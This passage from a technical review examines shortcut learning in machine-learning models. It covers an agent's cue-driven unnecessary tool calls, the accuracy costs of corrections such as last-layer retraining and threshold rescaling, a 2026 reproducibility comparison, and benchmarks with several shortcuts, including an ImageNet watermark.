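| Web index | DeepMath | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.0 |
| Web index | GSM8K | 0.9 | 40.1 | 0.2 |
| Reference | DeepMath | 1.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 |
| Reference | GSM8K | 1.2 | 21.3 | 0.1 |

Worst-group accuracy could easily fail to show this. With the web-index cue, the search rate on GSM8K rose by 39.2 points, but accuracy was 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without it, because the agent could ignore the search results and still solve the problem. The unnecessary searches still take time and cost money. Accuracy can also fall, as it did with the answer-tag cue, where it was 81.6%, compared with 93.4% without the cue.

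The reverse experiment produced no clear shortcut. When Yang and colleagues trained the agent with programming cues, such as a notebook header, on the maths problems, it used Python on factual questions about as often as it did after training without cues. They attribute this to the agent's competence with each tool. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual validation questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths, so it had learned to use only search well. Progress during training may be a better description than competence, since the untrained model was already more accurate on the maths test problems than on the factual ones. Programming cues on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, so the cue's meaning also mattered.

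The answer-tag shortcut also depended on how consistently the cue appeared with search. The increase on DeepMath was 21.7 points at 100% consistency, 11.7 at 80%, and zero at 70%. Each setting was run only once, so the threshold is approximate. It also doesn't carry over to reward models, which learn a strong length shortcut from data where the longer response is preferred only about 60% of the time.

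The correction uses GPT-5 Nano, a small language model, to evaluate each tool call separately. Given the question and the call, it judges whether a competent model would need the tool to answer correctly. Each unnecessary call lowers the reward by 0.5, so a correct answer with two such calls gets no more reward than a wrong answer with none.

This brought the cue's effect to almost zero in every case. Yang and colleagues say that accuracy was the same as or better than with training without a cue, but on DeepMath problems with the web-index cue it was 55.2%, compared with 59.0% without a cue in training. They report the corrected agent's results only on maths problems. An agent that had stopped searching would get the same search rates in the last column, so a full test would also need to count searches on factual questions that require them.

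## How much accuracy does removing a shortcut cost?

Suppose a core feature predicts the label correctly in 90% of cases and a shortcut does so in 95%, and that their errors are independent given the label. Only the shortcut is correct in 9.5% of cases, and only the core feature is correct in 4.5%. The shortcut is therefore correct about two-thirds of the time when they disagree, so the best predictor on this data always uses the shortcut's prediction. That predictor is 95% accurate on average but 0% accurate where the shortcut is wrong. A model that uses only the core feature is 90% accurate whether or not the shortcut is correct.

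No training method can avoid the five-point loss in this example, because following the shortcut was the best policy on the training distribution. But the shortcut may hold less often after deployment. If it holds in half of the cases, following it gives 50% accuracy, while using the core feature still gives 90%. The two models are equally accurate when the shortcut holds in 90% of cases.

More generally, suppose a correction lowers accuracy by $L$ points where the shortcut holds and raises it by $G$ points where the shortcut misleads. If $m$ is the share of misleading cases in use, the correction raises average accuracy when

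$$m>\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

Here $L=10$ and $G=90$, so the threshold is 10%. There would be no trade-off if the core feature were more reliable than the shortcut. If it were right 97% of the time, the best predictor would follow it whenever the two disagreed, and ignoring the shortcut would not reduce accuracy.

### What last-layer retraining costs

Kirichenko and colleagues measured how Deep Feature Reweighting affected both the model's reliance on shortcuts and its accuracy. The averages in the table weight each group by its share of the training data.

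| Benchmark | Worst-group gain | Average, standard training | Average, retrained | Average loss | Points gained per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 18.0 | 98.1 | 94.2 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| CelebA | 41.4 | 95.3 | 91.3 | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| MultiNLI | 8.8 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 0.7 | 12.6 |
| CivilComments | 14.5 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 4.9 | 3.0 |

Group DRO's averages in the same comparison were within 2 points of the retrained ones.

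With equal group weights, the loss on CelebA turns into a gain. Blond men make up only 0.9% of the training data, so their 53.1% error rate under standard training contributes less than half a point to the 4.7% average error. The equally weighted accuracy would be highest if all the remaining errors fell on the largest group, women who aren't blond, and even then it would be only 84.3%. After retraining, every group's accuracy is at least 88.3%, and a similar calculation gives an equally weighted average of at least 90.0%. Retraining therefore raises the equally weighted average by at least 5.7 points, although it lowers the original average by 4. On Waterbirds, equal weighting reduces the 3.9-point loss to at most 0.1 points, and there may even be a gain.

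The way average accuracy is weighted probably explains why some tables show no loss of accuracy. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), Learning from Failure raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.9% to 79.1% and average accuracy from 90.7% to 91.9%. When the training set had no minority examples, the average rose from 74.8% to 80.6%. If that average had been weighted by training shares, it would have ignored the minority groups, and a model that relied on the background would have scored far above 75%, so the average must have used other weights.

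Costs can also be much larger than in the first table. On UrbanCars, Deng and colleagues found that last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 78.1%, but lowered accuracy on data like the training data from 97.5% to 86.8%. Most of that loss was avoidable. They also trained a network with an added penalty on the distance between the average representations of examples with and without the shortcut, calculated separately for each class. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.7% and lost only 1.1 points on ordinary data, though the penalty needs shortcut labels for the training set. (Their table gives Group DRO the same accuracy, 74.1%, and the same spread in both columns, so one entry may be a copy of the other.)

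### Where the loss comes from

Some accuracy is lost because the shortcut carries real information about the class, as in the opening example. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs with random backgrounds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell slightly, which they attribute to the background being relevant to the class in those photographs. Few MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word, so ignoring these words can lower accuracy only slightly, which fits the small drop on that benchmark.

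Removing a shortcut can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged if the shortcut provides no information about them. Deng and colleagues put an artificial watermark on half of the ImageNet training images. Their penalty raised accuracy on watermarked test images from 52.6% to 75.6%, while accuracy on clean ones stayed at 76.0%.

A correction can also damage the core feature or the way the model uses it. Projecting out a shortcut direction does this if that direction overlaps the core direction. Fine-tuned language models can lose task performance in a similar way, although GRASP and spectral truncation kept most of it. The table gives a rough idea of the size of the loss, using experiments on texture and shape by Kirichenko and colleagues. It shows how often the network followed shape when an image's texture and shape conflicted, as a percentage, and the network's accuracy on ordinary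 images.

| Images used to retrain the last layer | Decisions by shape | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 21.4 | 76.0 |
| Ordinary and altered textures | 30.6 | 74.5 |
| Altered textures only | 34.0 | 65.1 |

Adding ordinary images to the retraining set kept nearly three quarters of the shift towards shape and cut the accuracy loss to about a seventh. So most of the 10.9-point loss in the bottom row must come from training the new last layer without ordinary photographs, rather than from giving up texture.

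Balancing the groups by discarding data can also lower accuracy. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) report an average accuracy on Waterbirds of 87.3% with subsampling and 95.1% with upweighting, which keeps all the data.

The worst group can still benefit from the smaller dataset. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers an explanation for linear classifiers. A max-margin classifier depends on the most extreme examples, and when features have heavy tails, a large group contains more extreme examples than a small one. These examples shift the decision boundary toward the small group, and discarding data from the large group restores the symmetry. In the paper's experiments, subsampling helped when classifiers used only the top few features of Waterbirds and CelebA, but the paper claims only that this effect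 might contribute to the success of subsampling.

Reweighting doesn't seem to need very precise groups. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), a method that doesn't use group labels flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as there were minority examples. Retraining with the flagged images still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the majority groups fell by one to two points. This was a single run on one dataset.

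### Losing accuracy when the core features suffice

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) prove that removing a shortcut can reduce accuracy even when the core features determine the label, the correction leaves those features intact, and no data is discarded.

The theory covers linear regression without noise, with fewer training examples than features. An input has core features $z$, the target is $y=\theta^*\cdot z$, and the shortcut is $s=\beta^*\cdot z$. The shortcut is computed from the core features, so it adds no information. Many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and the theory assumes that training finds the shortest one, as gradient descent does in this setting.

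Take two core features with true weights $\theta^*=(2,2)$ and a shortcut $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z=(1,0)$, so $s=1$ and $y=2$. Without the shortcut, the shortest solution puts weight 2 on $z_1$ and nothing on $z_2$, and its squared length is 4. With the shortcut, the model can put weight 1 on $z_1$ and weight 1 on $s$, for a squared length of only 2. Its prediction is then

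$$z_1+s=2z_1+\alpha z_2 .$$

The model with the shortcut gives a weight of $\alpha$ to $z_2$, a feature that was zero in its only training example. The true weight is 2. If $\alpha=1.5$, the model with the shortcut is off by 0.5 and the model without it is off by 2, so removal hurts. If $\alpha=-2$, the errors are 4 and 2, so removal helps. In general, removal hurts when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4 and helps when it is outside that range.

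For the general case, let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the directions that occur in the training data. The model without the shortcut learns the weights $\Pi\theta^*$ and treats every unseen direction as irrelevant. The model with the shortcut makes the same predictions as the weights

$$\Pi\theta^*+w\,(I-\Pi)\beta^*,\qquad w=\frac{\theta^*\cdot\Pi\beta^*}{1+\beta^*\cdot\Pi\beta^*}.$$

The extra term is in effect a guess about the unseen directions, based on how the shortcut depends on them. This guess can be accurate for one group and inaccurate for another. For example, with $\theta^*=(2,2,2)$, $\beta^*=(1,2,-2)$ and a training example in which only $z_1$ is nonzero, the model with the shortcut behaves as if its weights were $(2,2,-2)$. Removing the shortcut then hurts a group whose members differ mainly in $z_2$ and helps a group whose members differ mainly in $z_3$.

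Khani and Liang show that removing a shortcut can raise the error even with balanced data, where the shortcut and the target are unrelated in both the training and test sets. Whether it does depends on the core features. More data helps because it leaves fewer directions unseen in training, so subsampling should make the effect stronger.

To test for similar losses outside linear regression, they trained small two-layer networks on 1,000 labelled images, with and without the shortcut as an extra input. In one task, the network had to read the left-hand digit of a pair, and the shortcut was the label of the right-hand digit, which matched the left-hand one in 90% of cases. In the other, the network had to tell whether a celebrity wore lipstick, and the shortcut was whether they wore earrings. The last column is explained below.

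| Task and group | Share of data | With shortcut | Without shortcut | Without, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all | 100% | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Same digit | 90% | 96.6 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Different digits | 10% | 53.4 | 64.1 | 56.7 |
| Lipstick, all | 100% | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
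| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |

The losses are small on average and again depend on the weights. With equal group weights, removing the shortcut raises accuracy on the lipstick task from 73.3% to 77.6%. On the digits, $L$ is 1.8 points and $G$ is 10.7, so removal would raise overall accuracy if the digits differed in more than about 14% of cases. In a third test, on toxic comments, hiding identity terms lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%.

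These experiments don't isolate the mechanism in the proof, because a network trained on 1,000 images also misreads some digits, and the other digit's label is useful evidence about those, as in the opening example. Khani and Liang found that the gap shrank with more training data, but both explanations predict that.

Their remedy is robust self-training. The network that has the shortcut labels a large set of unlabelled examples, and a second network learns from these labels and the original ones without receiving the shortcut. In the linear theory, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first. This restores average accuracy, but the second model can also copy the first one's mistakes. On the digits, self-training recovered all of the lost average accuracy but lost most of the gain on pairs that differed. On the lipstick task, it recovered most of the lost average accuracy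 and kept almost all of the gain for people with earrings but no lipstick.

### Changing only the decision threshold

Some of the gain in worst-group accuracy doesn't require removing anything. Seo and Han multiply each class score of a trained model by a constant for that class, and choose the class with the largest product:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\; c_k\,p_k(x).$$

If there are two classes and the scores $p_k$ are probabilities, this rescaling adds $\log(c_1/c_2)$ to the log-odds of the first class, which is the same as moving the decision threshold. The network doesn't change. The best constants raised a standard model's worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8% on CelebA, but only from 76.3% to 81.6% on Waterbirds, where Group DRO reached 88.0%. Seo and Han argue that a standard model rescaled this way matches or beats many methods designed to correct shortcuts.

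The group proportions in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* may explain why the two benchmarks differ. Under the assumptions Matton and colleagues made for averaging over edits, the shortcut and the class proportions together add a fixed amount to the log-odds, regardless of the rest of the image. The table gives this amount before and after the single shift that best evens it out.

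| Benchmark and shortcut value | Class 1 | Before | Shift | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, women | Blond | −1.1 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| CelebA, men | Blond | −3.9 | +2.5 | −1.4 |
| Waterbirds, land | Waterbird | −4.1 | +1.2 | −2.9 |
| Waterbirds, water | Waterbird | +1.7 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

In CelebA, the model is biased towards "not blond" for both women and men, so one constant shift removes nearly two thirds of the bias against blond men. In Waterbirds, land backgrounds bias the model towards "landbird" and water backgrounds towards "waterbird", so a shift that reduces the bias against waterbirds on land increases the bias against landbirds on water. Separate constants for the two backgrounds would fix this, but they require knowing or estimating the background of every new image.

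The table also shows that rescaling leaves the shortcut in place. The gap between men and women in CelebA is about 2.8 both before and after rescaling, so the model relies on gender as much as it did. Worst-group accuracy rises because the model had predicted "blond" too rarely for both men and women. A large gain on CelebA is therefore poor evidence that a method has removed a shortcut, unless the method also beats a rescaled standard model.

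Earlier results had suggested the same. Menon, Rawat and Kumar, in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, proposed correcting a trained network by retraining its classification layer or changing its threshold. *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (2021) reports the surprising result that plain class weighting beat Learning from Failure and another method that doesn't use group labels on CelebA. *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization* (2022) notes that the class imbalance in CelebA makes it hard to tell whether the dataset is biased, and balances the classes before testing.

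The argument doesn't apply to every gain, though. Hill and colleagues varied the group ratio while keeping the classes balanced and giving each class the same ratio. The shortcut then biases predictions equally in both directions, so the best single shift is zero. Retraining the last layer on better-balanced groups still helped. The 6-point gap to Group DRO on Waterbirds is consistent with this.

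Rescaling also needs a validation set with group labels to find the constants, so it saves computation but not annotation. Deep Feature Reweighting can use the same labels. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that people with such labels should use them to find a better model, not merely to tune one. That seems right for Waterbirds. On CelebA, rescaling achieves most of the gain in worst-group accuracy that retraining does, so retraining may not be worth much extra effort if that metric is all that matters.

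### Choosing a point on the curve

Varying the constants gives one model a curve of average and worst-group accuracies, and the best average and best worst-group accuracy come from different settings. The setting that gives 82.8% on CelebA, for example, doesn't give the standard model's best average. Other methods have similar controls, such as $\gamma$ in automatic feature reweighting and the penalty weight in RR-ClArC.

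In the opening example, the curve is a straight line. Let a model follow the shortcut in a fraction $t$ of the disagreements and the core feature in the rest. Then

$$\text{average}=90+5t,\qquad \text{worst group}=90(1-t),$$

so every point of average accuracy costs 18 points in the worst group. If $m$ is known, one end of the line is always best, which means following the shortcut when $m$ is below 10% and ignoring it otherwise. Real curves usually bend, as in the texture experiment, where the first 9 points of shift towards shape cost 1.5 points of accuracy and the next 3.4 cost 9.4. Stopping at the bend is then often sensible.

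If nobody knows how often the shortcut will mislead in use, worst-group accuracy has a useful property. As long as accuracy within each group stays the same, no mixture of the groups can push the average below it. A developer could also set the lowest average accuracy they'd accept and maximise worst-group accuracy subject to that. Seo and Han summarise the results for all such limits in one number, which they call robust coverage:

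$$\int_0^1 \max_{c}\,\big\{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}}(c)\;:\;\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{average}}(c)\ge a\big\}\,da .$$

This compares whole curves, so it's fairer than comparing one setting of each method. But most of the integral covers limits that nobody would choose. If the setting with the best worst-group accuracy has an average accuracy of 90%, every limit from 0% to 90% contributes the same worst-group accuracy, and only limits above 90% reflect the trade-off.

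Research on fairness treats the same choice more formally. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study the frontier of models that can't improve in either fairness or accuracy without getting worse in the other. Finding this frontier exactly would require knowing the full data distribution, so they bound how far a model trained on limited data can fall from a chosen point on it. They also show that this shortfall affects groups unequally, so the designer has to decide how many examples to collect from each group.

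Small validation groups make it hard to choose between settings with similar accuracy. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 2.6 points. Two settings are practically indistinguishable if their worst-group accuracies differ by only a point or two. When many settings are compared, the validation accuracy of the best one also tends to overstate its accuracy on new data.

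## Do the gains hold in independent tests and with several shortcuts at once?

Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender's April 2026 paper, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, is the most direct comparison of retraining, representation editing and counterfactual examples. They tested five correction methods on datasets where most minority groups had only two validation images, compared with 133 in Waterbirds.

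### Five methods on the same biased networks

Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each of nine small datasets, using standard training, and then applied every method to the same biased network. Four tasks supplied eight of the datasets:

- In Squares, the label is the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- In Smiling, the shortcut is how bold a watermark is on a celebrity's photograph.
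- In Blond, the shortcut is gender.
- In Camelyon17, the label is whether tissue contains breast cancer metastases, and the shortcut is the colour cast of the hospital that made the slide.

Each task has a symmetric and an asymmetric version. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class has that skew and the other is evenly split. With 800 training and 200 validation images, a minority group has eight images for training and two for validation. The ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions and has 93 training images in its smallest group.

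Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on balanced data, Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses, P-ClArC projects out the shortcut's direction, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to it. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds edited images that a teacher has checked. Here, the first four methods used the true group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on much larger test sets, except for Follicles.

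| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
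| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean of the nine | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

Delzer and Bender ranked the methods by average accuracy with equal group weights. CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. Its mean was 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC, 75.2% for P-ClArC, 71.3% for Group DRO, 68.8% for DFR and 64.7% for the uncorrected networks. Its lead is smaller on worst-group accuracy, where it came first on four datasets and RR-ClArC on three.

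Three corrections lowered worst-group accuracy. DFR lowered it from 38.2% to 35.8% on symmetric Blond, a difference of about four photographs, because the smallest test group has 165. Group DRO lowered it by 2.5 points on symmetric Smiling. CFKD lowered it by 5.9 points on asymmetric Camelyon17, while average accuracy there stayed at 75.4%. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited slides but couldn't determine what had gone wrong, because they had no reference for a correct edit of a tissue slide.

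The differences in the Follicles row are too small to rank the methods. The percentages are consistent with test groups of 24 and 27 images, so DFR's 4.1-point lead is a difference of about one image.

### How fair is the comparison?

This test of CFKD isn't independent, because Bender is the first author of both earlier papers on the method and Delzer co-wrote the second. Two of the CFKD averages, 79.6% on symmetric Smiling and 78.7% on symmetric Camelyon17, are identical to ones in that second paper, so they may come from the same runs.

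Unlike the other methods, CFKD also had the help of a teacher, again a network trained on data without the correlation. The teacher judged up to 4,000 edits per dataset, four for each of 1,000 images. An expert could label the shortcut in the original images with a quarter as many judgements, but would find only ten images in each minority group, so the extra judgements do have some benefit.

DFR had the opposite problem. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend fitting the new last layer to held-out data, but Delzer and Bender reused training images because holding some back would have left even fewer for everything else. On most datasets, this gave DFR 32 images. The biased networks usually classified all 32 correctly already, so the loss was near zero and the last layer hardly changed. DFR worked on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly.

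Delzer and Bender also suggest that DFR did poorly on Squares because earlier layers separate simple features such as brightness better than the last layer does. Their own CFKD results are evidence against this explanation. In this comparison, CFKD also retrained only the last layer, starting from the same network, and reached an equally weighted average of 94.5% on symmetric Squares, compared with 52.1% for DFR. The representation evidently contained enough information about the small square, and DFR lacked new data. DFR's results in this comparison are therefore weak evidence about whether last-layer retraining is sufficient when someone has a proper held-out set.

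Group DRO was also at a disadvantage. It normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that had already fitted its training images, so its losses on them were already small. The test used only one biased network per dataset and one architecture, so the table doesn't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

### Choosing settings on two images

With two validation images, the measured accuracy of a minority group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender chose settings using an equally weighted average of the group accuracies. Misclassifying one of these two images lowers that average by 12.5 points, compared with about a quarter of a point for one of the 98 images in a symmetric majority group.

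A model that gets half of a minority group right will classify both validation images correctly a quarter of the time. If someone tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

$$1-0.75^{20}\approx 99.7\%.$$

Models fine-tuned from the same network make similar errors, so the real probability is lower than calculated. But a long search is still risky here, because each additional setting is another chance to get two images right by luck.

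The two ClArC methods needed the longest searches for good settings. For RR-ClArC, the penalty weight alone ranged from 0.1 to 10 million, and small changes in settings could alter the result drastically. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy was highest with the projection after layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with it after layer 6. On Follicles, P-ClArC's test average was 76.6% with the settings chosen on validation data, but would have been 81.1% with a different way of estimating the shortcut's direction. DFR and Group DRO had few settings to choose from, which probably made their results steadier.

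CFKD avoided using the two images by relying on the teacher's agreement to decide when to stop. This is an advantage if a reliable teacher exists, but it also means that some of CFKD's lead may come from better model selection rather than better training data.

### When SpRAy supplies the group labels

Delzer and Bender then repeated the experiments with group labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters attribution maps. They got usable labels for five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand, knowing what they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same labels.

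The quality of SpRAy's labels depended on the shortcut. They were almost perfect on Squares, but on symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces into the group with bold watermarks, and only six belonged there. The table gives worst-group accuracy first with true labels, then with SpRAy's.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 4.8 → 5.0 | 50.3 → 49.0 | 37.3 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 75.2 |
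| Squares, asymmetric | 50.0 → 45.2 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 63.0 → 32.2 | 81.0 → 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 34.1 → 18.8 | 4.8 → 40.8 | 27.6 → 34.6 | 32.6 → 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 60.5 → 57.5 | 75.6 → 38.6 | 65.3 → 32.2 | 54.9 → 34.7 |
| Follicles | 70.8 → 66.7 | 66.7 → 59.3 | 66.7 → 66.7 | 66.7 → 45.8 |

Worst-group accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 cases. On Camelyon17, three of the four methods ended up below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. Wrong labels can't explain all of the changes. P-ClArC lost 31 points on asymmetric Squares, where at least 98% of the labels in every group were right, and RR-ClArC gained 22 points on the symmetric version. Such large changes with nearly identical labels suggest that chance in choosing the settings matters about as much as the labels do.

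In one case, symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, the RR-ClArC model with the best validation score did badly on the test set, but the model ranked twelfth would have done about as well as the best one with true labels. The noisy labels were good enough for training but led to a poor choice of model.

### Larger benchmarks

The earlier broad comparisons had far more data. *Change is Hard* (Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. The algorithms improved accuracy on some kinds of underrepresented group but not others. Choosing models by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, worked surprisingly well. CelebA is a harder case because class accuracy there is a poor measure of accuracy on blond men.

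Joshi and colleagues' benchmark of eight methods on five image datasets tests last-layer retraining more fairly than the 2026 comparison does. They tried 16 random combinations of settings per method, reran the best three with three seeds each, and gave DFR a labelled validation set to retrain on. On SpuCoSun, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 67.3%, 38 points above standard training and within 3 points of balanced sampling. On the version with the fast shortcut, it was 68.2%, about 4 points above balanced sampling. DFR's gain therefore holds when other researchers test it, provided they have the labelled held-out data.

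The gain in worst-group accuracy came with a drop in average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, from 96.0% to 79.9% on SpuCoSun. Joshi and colleagues found that the gap between worst-group and average accuracy was harder for every method to close as the number of groups grew. With more classes, raising worst-group accuracy tended to lower average accuracy more.

### Medical images from several hospitals

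In medicine, the shortcut is often a trace of where an image came from. Camelyon17 is the clearest example in the 2026 comparison, and no method was consistently best on it. RR-ClArC did best on the symmetric version. On the asymmetric version, Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy and DFR had the highest average accuracy.

In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) trained networks on skewed and roughly balanced versions of three medical datasets. The table shows the percentage-point gap between the best and worst groups on a balanced test set for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT).

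| Dataset | Shortcut feature | ResNet, skewed | ResNet, balanced | ViT, skewed | ViT, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Recorded sex | 41 | 12 | 37 | 10 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | Medical centre | 40 | 28 | 32 | 11 |
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | Source collection | 25 | 11 | 38 | 14 |

The balanced training sets were about as large as the skewed ones, so more images can't explain the improvement. But balancing required thousands of minority examples. In Camelyon17, the smallest group had 5,314 images in the balanced data, compared with 500 in the skewed data. Even with balanced data, the ResNet still had a gap of 28 points. Some of that gap may exist because one centre's slides are harder to read, which correcting for the shortcut wouldn't fix.

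Neither experiment includes a test on a hospital left out of the training data. A network could learn to ignore the difference between the centres in its training data and still fail on images from a new scanner. The generative classifiers from 2025 were tested on tissue slides from a new hospital, and they outperformed standard training.

### What happens when there are two shortcuts?

In the 2026 comparison, SpRAy found shortcuts that nobody had planned. In Blond, it often grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender. In Camelyon17, it found a black bar across a few slides from one hospital, all of which showed healthy tissue. Accuracies for groups defined by gender or hospital might not show whether a correction had made the network rely more on these cues.

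Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), built the UrbanCars dataset to test models with two shortcuts at once. Each picture shows a car with a second object beside it, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the second object each match the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the images, only the background is misleading in 4.75%, only the object is misleading in another 4.75%, and both are misleading in 0.25%.

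A small regression shows how correcting one shortcut can strengthen another. Code the label, the background $b$ and the object $c$ as $+1$ for urban and $-1$ for country, and predict the label from $b$ and $c$ alone by least squares. Each has a correlation of 0.9 with the label and 0.81 with the other, so both get the weight

$$\frac{0.9}{1+0.81}\approx0.50 .$$

Reweighting the data so that the background no longer predicts anything reduces the background's weight to zero and raises the object's to 0.9. The table gives the resulting scores for an urban car, for which a positive score is correct.

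| Misleading cue | Before correction | After balancing the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.99 | +0.9 |
| Background only | 0 | +0.9 |
| Object only | 0 | −0.9 |
| Both | −0.99 | −0.9 |

Before the correction, the two cues cancelled out when only the object was misleading, so a weak signal from the car itself could have determined the answer. After the correction, the object outweighs that signal. Worst-group accuracy might not reflect this change at all, because the model misclassified the group with two misleading cues before the correction and still does.

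Li and colleagues measure how far accuracy drops below the average, weighted by each group's share of the training data. They measure this drop separately for images where only the background is unusual, images where only the object is, and images where both are. Across the methods they tested, including ones designed to reduce shortcuts, they found that reducing one drop tended to increase another.

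If someone labels both shortcuts, methods for labelled groups can balance all eight groups at once, as Joshi and colleagues did on UrbanCars. This doesn't scale to many shortcuts because some groups become too small. In a class of 4,000 images, two independent shortcuts that each fail on 5% of images would both fail on an average of ten images. With a third such shortcut, all three would fail on an average of 0.5 images.

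### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a previously unnoticed shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, probably the names of carton factories or their contacts, but no carton photograph in the validation set has one. The researchers tested whether networks use the watermark by adding a similar one to every validation image, and called the result ImageNet-W.

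| Model | Accuracy, ordinary images | Change with watermark | Change on cartons | Change in average probability of "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ResNet-50, altered textures | 60.1 | −17.3 | +52 | +4.91 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.5 | −14.8 | +22 | +1.92 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on LAION | 72.7 | −4.9 | +12 | +0.03 |
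| MAE ViT-H/14 | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 | +0.43 |

CutMix pastes part of one training image into another, LAION is a collection of captioned web images, and MAE pretrains a network to fill in hidden parts of images. All changes are in percentage points.

ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Most of this 26.7-point loss probably has a cause other than the carton shortcut, such as the watermark covering part of the object, because the average probability of "carton" (last column) rose by less than 8 points. The change on cartons is more specific evidence of the shortcut, since every model in the table recognised more of them, whereas a watermark that merely got in the way would make them harder to recognise.

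The second row gives some evidence that shortcuts trade off against each other. Training on images with altered textures weakens the texture shortcut, but the watermark helped the network trained this way more on cartons than it helped the ordinary network. However, its average probability of "carton" over all images rose less than the ordinary network's, so the two measures disagree about whether it relied more on the watermark.

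Larger models and more data helped but didn't solve the problem. MAE was the most accurate model in the table and lost the least accuracy overall, but adding the watermark still raised its accuracy on cartons by 30 points. LAION also contains watermarked cartons, which would explain why CLIP learned the shortcut despite training on far more images.

### Correcting several known shortcuts

Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble method needs a list of the shortcuts but no shortcut labels on individual images. For each shortcut, someone supplies an edit that changes it. On ImageNet, the edits are style transfer for texture, new backgrounds, and randomly added watermarks. The method trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit on top of a shared network, instead of training one classifier on all the edits together. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new image contains,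 and the method uses that estimate to weight the last layers.

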